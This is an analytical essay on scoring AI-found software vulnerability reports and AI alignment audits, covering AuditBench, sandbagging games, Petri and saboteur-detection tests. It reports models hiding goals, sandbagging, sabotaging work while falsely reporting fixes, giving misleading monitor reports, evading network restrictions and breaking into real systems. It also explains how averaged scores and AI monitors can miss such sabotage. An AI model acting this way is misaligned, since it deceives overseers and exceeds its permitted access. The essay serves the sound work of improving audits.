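In every row, precision is 100% and reviewer yield is one confirmed finding per two hours of review. Neither measure would show that the team had stopped fixing bugs. The stricter yield that Pesoli and colleagues propose, accepted fixes per maintainer-hour, would fall to zero in the last row.

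In practice, a team would stop assessing reports once it had enough bugs to fix, and the most serious bug might be in a report nobody had read. Some triage therefore has to come before fixing, and a reliable severity rating could save more time than a small improvement in precision.

### Do suggested patches help?

An AI agent can send a proposed patch with its finding. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) promises one, or a way to reduce the danger, wherever possible. Whether it saves time depends on how often the patch is right. If a maintainer needs r hours to review a patch, a share q of the patches are good enough to use, and a bad one means writing the fix from scratch, the average time per fix is

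r + (1 − q) f

The patch saves time only if q, the fraction of patches that are usable, is greater than r/f, the time to review a patch divided by the time to write a fix. If review takes one hour and writing a fix takes six, more than one patch in six has to be usable.

Published results fall on both sides of the break-even point. At the CVE Program forum, Chris Nims of Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. At that rate, the average fix in the example would take 2.2 hours instead of six. Kroah-Hartman asked a model for problems in the Linux kernel and received 60, each with a fix. About a third were wrong. If two thirds of the patches were usable, the average would be three hours. At curl, only a few of OSS-Scanner's patches were almost exactly right. If that meant one in ten, the average would be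 6.4 hours, slightly longer than with no patch.

Part of the difference may come from who has the model write the patch. The CNCF advises reporters to include a tested fix but warns that the final one may look quite different, because maintainers know the code better and can direct a model more effectively. A company patching its own software also knows its code well. Many of Anthropic's partners now use Mythos to write patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

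Patches that take little effort to write can shorten triage too. Nims argued that engineers sometimes spend longer debating whether a bug is exploitable than it would take to fix it. If a good patch already exists, the team can apply it without settling the question. But a hasty patch can break something or introduce a new flaw, and a project still has to test any patch, publish a release and persuade people to install it. Anthropic's 629 patches are fixes that projects have released, and many users may not have installed them.

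### How often do others find the same flaw?

A finding that waits in a queue leaves the fault in the software. So does a real finding that a filter or a tired reviewer rejects, except that then nobody is planning to fix it. The cost of either depends largely on whether an attacker finds the fault first. If an attacker has a chance h of finding it on any given day, the chance of this happening within d days is

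1 − (1 − h)ᵈ

If attackers had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a fault each day (an invented figure), the chance that they would find it before it was fixed would be about 3% for a 30-day wait, 9% for 90 days and 31% for a year. If they became three times as likely to find it each day, a 30-day wait would carry about the same risk as a 90-day wait did before.

Two studies from 2017, before AI tools were common, estimated how often different people find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined about 200 working attacks that their owners had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris used records of duplicate reports for browsers and other popular software, and estimated a yearly rate of 15 to 20%. Their rate may be higher because many people search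 that software for bounties. If rediscoveries were spread evenly over the year, about 1 to 5% of flaws would be found again within 90 days.

Rediscovery appears to be much more common in 2026. Tarreau said that the kernel's security list now received duplicates daily, which had never happened before. One duplicate among five to ten reports a day would be a rate of 10 to 20%. Duplicates can arrive within hours of each other, and according to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day. Two of the first 14 catalogue entries from OpenAI's Codex Security described flaws that somebody else had also reported, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI launches Codex Security to find, validate, and patch software vulnerabilities*.

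None of these figures is a yearly rate like those from 2017, and 14 entries are too few for a reliable percentage. Anthropic also says it is seeing more rediscovery but does not publish a number. People reported these findings, so the duplicates are only indirect evidence of what attackers know. But attackers can run similar tools and would have no reason to report the results.

When bugs are rediscovered more often, wrongly rejecting a report also does less harm, because another researcher is more likely to send the same bug again. This holds whether a reviewer or an automatic filter rejected it. But no one else will report an unusual flaw that only one agent can find, so a filter that rejects unusual findings could do more harm than you would expect from its overall loss rate.

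VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and has so far found evidence that attackers used two of them. This is weak evidence that delay is safe, because attackers may use a flaw without anyone noticing, and a flaw in the catalogue often already has a fix. Delay matters most for the thousands of flaws that are still unpatched and secret.

### Report everything, or only what someone can fix?

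Because rediscovery is rising, some people think finders should report everything quickly. The kernel's documentation now tells people to treat vulnerabilities found with AI as public and to send them straight to the relevant maintainers. Torvalds wrote that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*). On this view, holding a report back protects nobody, because an attacker with the same tool may already have found the bug. A private list also leads to more duplicates, since reporters cannot see what others have sent.

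Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about deadlines. For vulnerabilities it reports from January 1, 2027, it will normally publish after 30 days if their severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, down from 90 days for both. It argues that the old limit was based on the assumption that a bug would stay private for months and that people would write fixes at human speed.

The opposite conclusion is that finders should send only what a project can fix. A report protects no users if nobody has time to read it, and reading it takes time that the team could spend fixing other bugs. The CNCF wants people to find flaws before attackers do, but it tells them not to file minor ones they would not spend their own time following up. Robert Hansen of the company Rude Evidence told the CVE Program forum that organisations cannot fix everything and should look at which flaws attackers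 use.

Anthropic agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a large number of findings, and offers OSS-Scanner's unchecked reports only to projects that volunteer. Pogorelec reports that the service is meant for teams that already keep up with verified severe reports, and that they can pause it. Findings that no person has checked have no publication deadline. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that even Anthropic's raw reports were as good as those from people, and that a working attack let engineers verify a bug at once. A project that can verify reports this quickly loses little by accepting more of them.

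Which approach is better depends largely on how severe the bug is. A severe report can go to the front of the queue, as the one about curl's worst flaw did in September, so a delay in sending it delays the fix. A minor report sent to a team that already has months of minor bugs waiting might not get any bug fixed sooner. Since models overstate severity, somebody has to check the rating first, and it makes sense for the finder to do that instead of leaving it to volunteers.

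When confirmed bugs are held back, maintainers cannot fix them, switch off a dangerous feature or warn users. They also cannot notice that three reports have the same cause. A short list of the waiting bugs, with the severity and location of each, could let maintainers choose among them without reading every report in full.

In April, Schneier wrote in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Shorter deadlines make that harder. In May, severe bugs found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, presumably counting only those patched by then. A single developer who received three severe bugs on the same day and spent two weeks on each would finish the third fix after 42 days, 12 days after the normal deadline for publishing the flaw.

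## How are agents that audit AI models scored, and what do the scores leave out?

A maintainer can usually settle a claim about a software bug by reading the code or running code that reproduces it. A claim that an AI model has a hidden goal is much harder to settle, because nobody can find the goal by reading the billions of numbers that make up the model. If an alignment audit (a systematic search for unintended or hidden behaviour) finds nothing, the model may be fine or the auditors may have missed something.

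In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it. Because the planted behaviour is known, the game can measure recall, which a real audit can't.

A person can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are few expert auditors to recruit. So Anthropic had AI agents play instead. Researchers can start the same agent from scratch as often as they like, and give it a different tool each time to see which ones help.

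### What the scores of July 2025 count

Anthropic tested three agents, each in a different game. One of them, the investigator, had to find a goal that researchers had trained one model to hide. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into something readable. It succeeded in 13% of single runs. Because every run used the same model, this rate doesn't measure what share of hidden goals the agent would find across many models. Three of four human teams had found the same goal in an earlier game, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

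The investigator tended to stick with an early idea. Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and added an outer layer that combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would find the right answer at least once about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), but someone would still have to pick it out of four reports. The 13% and 42% scores may both be too high, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test.

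A researcher names a behaviour, such as excessive agreement with users, and the second agent writes and runs a test of how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, the test could distinguish a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. This is the only one of the three scores that clearly depends on avoiding false alarms, since a test that flagged every model would fail. But the researcher names the behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to discover it. Most of the agent's failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

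The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and looks for anything concerning. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, a recall of 70%. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review, and the score doesn't depend on how many there were. In a hypothetical case where a reviewer spends three minutes on each transcript, confirming the 7 behaviours from 200 transcripts would take ten hours, or 0.7 behaviours an hour. With 1,000 transcripts it would take 50 hours, or 0.14 behaviours an hour.

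### Ten guesses in AuditBench

Results from one model with one hidden goal may not hold for others, so AuditBench covers 14 planted behaviours across 56 models. The behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to admit it.

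The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the target model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also has one other tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set-up, for a total of 11,648 audits.

The basic agent succeeded about 37% of the time and the best tools more than 50%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of March 2026. They later found a fault in the training data of some models, retrained them and ran the experiments again. The revised paper gives these results, among others:

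| What the agent had | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and batches of openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

With the last three tools, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time, and the agent sees what the target does with all of them.

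When its time is up, the agent cuts its list of suspected behaviours to at most ten. A second language model compares the list with the true description, and the audit succeeds if any guess matches. The guess must be specific, so "the model is biased" would not count. But a list with one right guess and nine wrong ones scores the same as a list with only the right guess.

Precision is 10% in the first case and 100% in the second. If we reuse the invented times from earlier, 60 minutes to confirm a finding and 30 to reject one, a reviewer needs five and a half hours to check the first list and one hour for the second.

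The published success rate can't tell these two kinds of agent apart. Suppose that each of ten guesses has an independent chance q of being right. The chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

and this comes to 58% when q is only 8.3%. An agent whose first guess was right 58% of the time, and which then added nine wild guesses, would get the same score.

Suppose one agent submits ten guesses in each of 100 audits and succeeds in 58 of those audits, with one right guess in each. Reviewers need about 529 hours to check all 1,000 guesses, and they confirm 0.11 behaviours an hour. A second agent submits one guess per audit and is right in 30 audits out of 100. Reviewers need 65 hours and confirm 0.46 behaviours an hour. AuditBench would rank the second agent below the agent that can only chat, although reviewers spend less than a quarter as long per confirmed behaviour as they do with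 the first agent.

An agent could even do well without looking at the model. If it had seen the list of 14 behaviours, it could submit the same ten every time and succeed on 40 of the 56 models, or 71%, which is better than the best tool. The agents in the experiment did not have the list, so they didn't get their scores this way, but the scoring rule would not have penalised it. Even the lenient accuracy rule of the AI Cyber Challenge would have taken away about two thirds of an agent's points for being right once in ten submissions.

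There is still a case for the rule. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to compare tools, and a tool that gets the right behaviour onto a list of ten has helped. Every set-up is allowed the same number of guesses, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Missing a dangerous behaviour could also be far worse than spending a few hours on checking. Under its instructions, the agent should submit close to the maximum number of guesses if the evidence supports that many, including ones it is less sure of. It must also support each guess with quotations from the model and with similar situations in which the behaviour did not appear, which should make wrong guesses quicker to reject.

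The 58% score doesn't measure the chance that a given accusation is true. If the agent always made ten accusations and at most one was true, that chance would be 5.8%.

### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent find the behaviour. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

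The first is that agents often don't use the tool. They never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The version that writes inputs in batches avoids this by automating most of the work.

Agents can also see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour made a model grow peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for flattery and missed the behaviour.

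The third problem is that agents follow false leads. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its effort investigating them. Petri's reports caused a milder form of this problem because its standard scenarios are mostly about sabotage, which has little to do with the 14 behaviours. Agents that read the reports questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with reports used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as a drive for self-preservation. Compared with agents that had chat alone, they found a tendency to defer to users in more runs (41 of 64, up from 17) but an excessive concern for animal welfare in fewer (37, down from 60).

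The agent in AuditBench has to stop after writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so false leads from a low-precision tool use up tokens it needs, much as they would use up a reviewer's limited hours. AuditBench's scores reflect this loss, but they don't count the time a reviewer would spend checking the agent's own wrong guesses.

### Which tests count a false accusation?

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, and the agent is told this. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an agent would report a problem in a model with nothing planted in it, and it doesn't penalise agents that always report one.

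Sheshadri and colleagues came closest to checking other accusations after the audits, when they had a language model search 11,060 audit transcripts for signs of misbehaviour they had not planted. They could reproduce one problem it found. In about 20% of the transcripts, the model continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. This fault led them to correct the training data. The other suspected behaviours appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 attempts to reproduce them, so they were either very rare or not real tendencies of the models.

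An agent that had reported the invented messages would have been right but received no credit, much like Liu and Böhme's code auditor when it found real vulnerabilities that were not on the list. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have other faults left over from the original model, so some of the guesses scored as wrong in AuditBench may be correct.

A tool can score highest on AuditBench and still produce many false positives. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that gets a model to describe behaviours it has learned. AuditBench's agent succeeded 59% of the time with this add-on, compared with 53% for the next best tool in AuditBench's earlier results. Shenoy and colleagues list a "high false positive rate" among the limitations. When a model lacks the behaviours used to train the add-on, the add-on still tends to make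 it report having some of them.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which false accusations did count against the investigators. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. A team of three or four investigators received five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless, but the opposing team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the investigators. To win outright, the investigators had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbagging models and 50% or less for every harmless one, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

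The auditors lost. After 160 person-hours, a month of full-time work for one person, they had flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three harmless models, which is a precision of 25% and a recall of 50%. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, and the harmless models were probably more confusing than an ordinary model would be. But the test needed harmless models, because if the score had counted only the sandbaggers found, the team could have earned a perfect score by accusing all five models without investigating them.

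Shenoy and colleagues later tried their add-on on the same two sandbaggers. It produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that don't sandbag. Over many responses, this difference is a useful signal, and the human team had struggled to find one. But a single claim is weak evidence. If one model in 100 were sandbagging, a claim in one randomly chosen response would be right about 2% of the time.

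### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

All of these scores come from tests on deliberately altered models. Anthropic accepts that planted behaviours may differ from those that arise by accident, but only planted ones come with a known answer to score against. It is unclear whether using planted behaviours makes auditing look easier or harder than it is.

Models given faults on purpose to test auditors may be easier or harder to audit than models whose faults arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model to show one specific behavior changes a small part of it in ways that tools can detect, so their models may be easier to audit than a real one whose faults are more spread out. Taylor and colleagues think that the models they trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, may be harder to detect than models that learned to do so by accident. A model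 that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the auditors and be even harder to detect.

AuditBench tests agents on four kinds of model. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded on 51.3% of audits for the easiest kind and 22.2% for the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest kind, but on the hardest no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model because nobody knows which kind is most like a future model with a real hidden fault. The overall figure of 58% is an average over the mixture they chose, and would change with a different mixture.

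The training can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared pairs of models that showed a planted behaviour equally often. In one pair, one model chatted normally while the other kept repeating itself. They also retrained 80 published models by a gentler method and compared how well an auditing agent did before and after retraining with each of nine interpretability tools. One tool, which reads a model's likely next words from its intermediate calculations, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Damaged test models can therefore make a useful tool look worse than it is. Other side effects can make a tool look better by leaving obvious traces of the planted behaviour in a model's internal activity.

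AuditBench has been listed among the projects that had checked only whether the planted behaviour was present. The revised AuditBench paper goes somewhat further, reporting that three of the retrained models kept 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions, though they sometimes invented facts or went off topic.

The other reply to the objection is to use the agents on real models. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude 4, and its red-teaming agent found behaviours that the company later described in its published assessment. This shows that the agents can find behaviours nobody planted, but without an answer key, nobody can tell what they missed. In a later Anthropic test, the agent working alone identified only one of three models trained to commit sabotage.

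Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, compare suspected behaviours against controls on real models. They give a model a brief, restricted round of training on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster than one that doesn't. The method separated seven AuditBench models from the unaltered original. It also worked on a fault that nobody had planted, in which one of Alibaba's Qwen models tends to claim that it has run code when it hasn't. Restricted training brought this behaviour to 64% of the level reached with full training, while two control behaviours stayed at zero.

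An auditor can use this method without knowing what triggers a behaviour, but must already suspect the behaviour. The method could help an auditor check the ten guesses on an agent's list. Kane and colleagues picked AuditBench models that showed their behaviour clearly, and have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Scores without an answer key

Audits of real models need a different kind of score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit that used Petri. An auditing model put each target model through 16 scenarios, up to 20 times each. Each scenario gave the target a task and an unnecessary opportunity to weaken some control over itself. A judge model graded each conversation from 1 to 10. The published score is the share of conversations graded 7 or higher, meaning the target attempted or carried out a clear violation.

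This rate estimates how often a model misbehaves in the chosen scenarios, as long as the judge grades correctly, so it depends heavily on which scenarios the auditors choose. It is neither precision nor recall. Beam's rate for one behaviour, keeping itself running without permission, was 0.3, and every case came from a single scenario.

The scenarios may also be unconvincing. An auditor that invents a whole working environment tends to produce contrived situations, contradictions and hints that the conversation is a test, according to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026). If a model behaves well because it has spotted the test, its low score for bad behavior doesn't predict how it will behave in use. The paper instead starts from a real coding session and has the auditor continue it.

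A person who reads some of the transcripts can catch errors that the score doesn't show. In *ANCHOR*, an audit of how AI agents respond to malicious users, Song and Qi (2026) overturned two of the automatic judge's verdicts after reading the records. In the Beam audit, the judge's grades could mislead even when they were correct. Several of the models compared with Beam scored zero on a scenario that gave them a chance to copy themselves elsewhere before a shutdown. The transcripts showed that some of these models had never considered copying themselves, because they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

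## What does a human reader add when agents audit transcripts?

In January 2026 Anthropic compared what an auditing agent found on its own with what a person found by reading the agent's output. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were harmless. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which versions were the saboteurs.

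The agent was Anthropic's own version of Petri. In Petri, one model turns a short instruction into a conversation with the tested model, and a second model, the judge, scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has now handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral.

The test used about 700 starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues do not say whether 2,100 is the total or the number per model. It is probably per model, because they used the settings of a real audit, and a later real audit had 2,300 transcripts per model, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit* (2026). In that case, the five models would have produced about 10,500 transcripts. At three minutes each (an invented figure), Bowman could have read 40 in two hours, or fewer than one in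 250.

Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two harmless models. Petri's summary reports and average scores revealed only one of the saboteurs.

### Why the averages hid two saboteurs

Petri's judge almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its scores and summaries for individual transcripts, but the signal disappeared when Petri combined thousands of transcripts into one report and one set of averages. All five models behaved more erratically than the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had released, so even the harmless ones had many transcripts with mildly bad scores. Treutlein and colleagues think these scores probably obscured the sabotage.

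Suppose, for example, that a model's 2,100 transcripts score about 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour, except for ten clear cases of sabotage that score 10. Those ten raise the average by 10 × 8 / 2,100, or about 0.04 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the averages of two identical models would often differ by more than 0.04 points by chance. But sorting the transcripts by score would put the ten cases at the top.

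Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one, a user asked the model to repair a crashed program that checked AI output for signs of deception. The model made the checks return nothing and reported that it had fixed the program. Sorting by a score for bizarre behaviour also turned up many examples, so ranking transcripts in more than one way can help.

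A reader with little time can tolerate many false flags if the real cases are near the top of the list. If one in five of the highest-scoring transcripts shows sabotage, the reader will find a case after five transcripts on average, or 15 minutes at three minutes each. Precision across the whole list hardly matters, because the reader will never see most of it. Reviewing a harmless model takes longer, because there is no case to find and the reader has to decide when to stop.

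### Red flags on the harmless models

The harmless models had alarming transcripts too. In the worst one, a harmless model acting as a monitor gave a false and misleading report. Bowman could not find any other clear sabotage by that model and kept the probability that it was harmful below 50%. A reader who judged a model harmful from a single alarming transcript would have flagged at least four of the five models, for a precision of at most 75%.

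The same thing happened in an earlier exercise with four subtly misaligned models, which Anthropic describes in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four, but also found milder problems in the four models used for comparison. In both exercises, the reader had to judge how bad the behaviour was and whether there was more of it. A real audit would take longer than Bowman's two hours, because someone would also follow up the red flags.

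Five models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would be right. Bowman caught all three saboteurs, but the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. The true rate of false accusations could be as high as 78%, because only two of the models were harmless. Bowman was also the only auditor and had unusual experience of this work.

None of the saboteurs had learned to hide their sabotage. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Bowman more chances to catch them. If a model's sabotage looked like honest mistakes, no single transcript would stand out, so ranking transcripts would not help. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that auditors might then need to compare average performance across many tasks, which they have not seen their agents do effectively.

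People can also miss the problem when they read the right transcript. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, the sabotage was hidden, and the human auditors' ratings would correctly pick out the sabotaged research from a pair of one sabotaged and one honest piece 59% of the time, not significantly better than chance. The best AI auditor reached 73%, although only the humans could run experiments.

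A human reader can't find behaviour that the auditing agent never elicits. In Anthropic's most recent exercise, a model wrote flawed code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, but Anthropic's monitoring of models in use detected it.

### How well do AI judges agree with people?

Reading the highest-scored transcripts works only if the judge's scores roughly match a careful reader's. Anthropic tested this for Bloom, which measures how often a model shows one behaviour named by a researcher. Its companion, Petri, explores how a model behaves in varied situations.

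Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared the scores with those of 11 AI judges. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure for Opus could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.92. Each behaviour had only three or four transcripts, too few to tell whether Opus was worse at judging some behaviours than others.

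Opus and the human scorers agreed most on transcripts with very low or very high scores, which suits a reader who starts with the highest scores. The few large disagreements involved technical transcripts or borderline behaviour. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of these two Claude models, so other models might do better with instructions written for them.

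The judges also differed in consistency. When Gupta and colleagues had models score each of 50 transcripts five times, the Claude models' scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied a lot. An inconsistent judge could rank the same transcript near the top of the list one time and far down the next. But consistent scores can still be wrong, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists known weaknesses of AI judges, including a preference for longer answers and for their own writing.

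A scanner and a human reader can agree almost perfectly when the behaviour is easy to define. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* describes a scanner that looks for models refusing a task. On 400 samples, its choice among four labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time. Reading the results still helped the researchers improve the scanner. They noticed that some models gave up and claimed the task was impossible, so they widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include this.

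Agreement was much lower in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, where scanners looked for flaws in tests of AI agents. People checked 742 of the scanners' verdicts, including many on transcripts with no flag. The table gives recall as published, and precision as calculated from recall and the F1 score, which combines the two:

| Flaw in the test | Verdicts checked | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | Sonnet 4.6 recall | Sonnet 4.6 precision |
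|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model could see the answer | 333 | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 163 | 25% | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| The model could guess the answer | 79 | 93% | 61% | 44% | 70% |
| Broken tools | 167 | 74% | 17% | 17% | 12% |

GPT-5.4 caught most of the broken tools, but only about one in six of its flags was correct. Commands often fail during a task, and GPT-5.4 could not tell which failures the test's designers had intended. In one test, for example, the agent is supposed to install missing software. A reader who knows this can dismiss a whole group of flags at once, so reviewing them takes much less time than the low precision suggests.

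The two scanners often disagreed, which can help rank transcripts for review. For visible answers, precision was about 66% and recall 39% when the researchers combined the scores so that the scanners had to broadly agree. When a flag from either scanner was enough, precision fell to about 36% and recall rose to 75%. A reader could start with the transcripts flagged under the stricter rule, then read the other flagged transcripts if there was time.

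The human labels are imperfect too. The graders could see the scanners' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree, and they may have overlooked flaws in long transcripts. The scanners also found some problems that people reading transcripts at random would probably have missed. For example, in one task the model was supposed to run a program and read the labels off the resulting chart, but it found them in the chart's source code.

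Anthropic's evidence on Petri, from the Mythos Preview audit, is a general judgement rather than a percentage. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the audit and from its monitoring of training. They chose a substantial minority of these without using the AI's scores, for example at random or by keyword search. They did not find many important cases that the scoring had missed.

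Even when the judge scores every transcript correctly, someone may need to read a few to explain the result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the test situations more realistic, and several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and some models had missed them, so the drop may not have reflected better behaviour.

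### From millions of transcripts to four incidents

Developers now search far more transcripts than people could read. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts while training Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them and rated how concerning each summary was, and several researchers read summaries and related transcripts. The Opus-based tool flagged the model for gaining unauthorised access in about 200 of every 100,000 training episodes. The model tried to get around network restrictions to reach the internet in about 50 of every 100,000 episodes, and succeeded in about ten.

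Anthropic also monitors how its staff use its models. One AI monitor flagged 1.2% of the traffic it covered, and another 1%. Other tools then filter out common false alarms and pick out the most concerning actions, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. According to the system card, the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. If these figures cover similar traffic, fewer than one flag in 100 was for such an attempt. Researchers can work with such low precision only because the filters remove most flags before anyone reads them.

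Before allowing wide internal use, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an early version of the model with Petri and other methods. The tests did not catch the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only during later monitored use. Anthropic gives several reasons, including that very long tasks are hard to simulate with Petri and that rare behaviour takes many transcripts to find. If a model did something in one conversation in 1,000, the chance of it appearing at least once in 2,100 transcripts would be 88%. At one in 10,000, the chance would be 19%, and reading the transcripts more carefully would not raise it.

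The largest search began after Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, which a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, according to its assessment of the incidents. An AI agent had helped choose which transcripts to scan, and it overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic identified that set in August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident in it.

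Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read them.

People still had to interpret the incidents. In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had often written in their reasoning. After a closer analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss strong evidence that the targets were real. It now regrets basing such strong claims only on what the models had said. Some new AI monitors that Anthropic later tried on the transcripts would have missed the most worrying incident, because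 they too accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### When there is no reproducer

A suspicious passage in a transcript is harder to test than a software crash, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. A second run that goes well doesn't prove the first was harmless.

The closest substitute is to restart the model many times from one point in the transcript and count how often it takes each action. Anthropic did this with the security incidents, and it changed the interpretation of one of them. A research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but in most of the reruns it carried on, so the reassuring outcome may have been luck.

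Anthropic also edited the evidence the models saw. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue its attack when there were clues that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when there was unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet. These experiments reveal much more about the cause than a simple rerun, but they are too slow to use on every flagged transcript because somebody has to design them for each case.

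In other cases the facts are clear, but people disagree about what they mean. In one cybersecurity test, a model broke into a program using a secret key that it seemed to have memorized in training. Two scanners and a human grader detected this, but none could determine whether it was cheating or a fair use of public knowledge. Rerunning the test would not settle the question, just as curl's maintainers could not use a reproducer to decide whether a bug was a vulnerability.

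Tools can at least help reviewers quickly check that a passage exists. AI scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript, so *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* advises teams to make scanners cite the relevant lines. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that links each claim an AI judge makes about a long task to the part of the transcript it describes. A reviewer can then reject an invented claim in seconds and spend the time on what the real passages mean.

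A transcript can also matter more than a typical bug report, because one real case can settle a question about the whole model. One clear, confirmed act of deliberate sabotage is reason enough for a company to hold the model back. Ten more examples would raise the number of confirmed findings per hour but hardly change the decision, much like duplicate reports of the same bug. Anthropic says in its introduction to Petri that individual cases of concerning behaviour are worth investigating whatever the average scores are.

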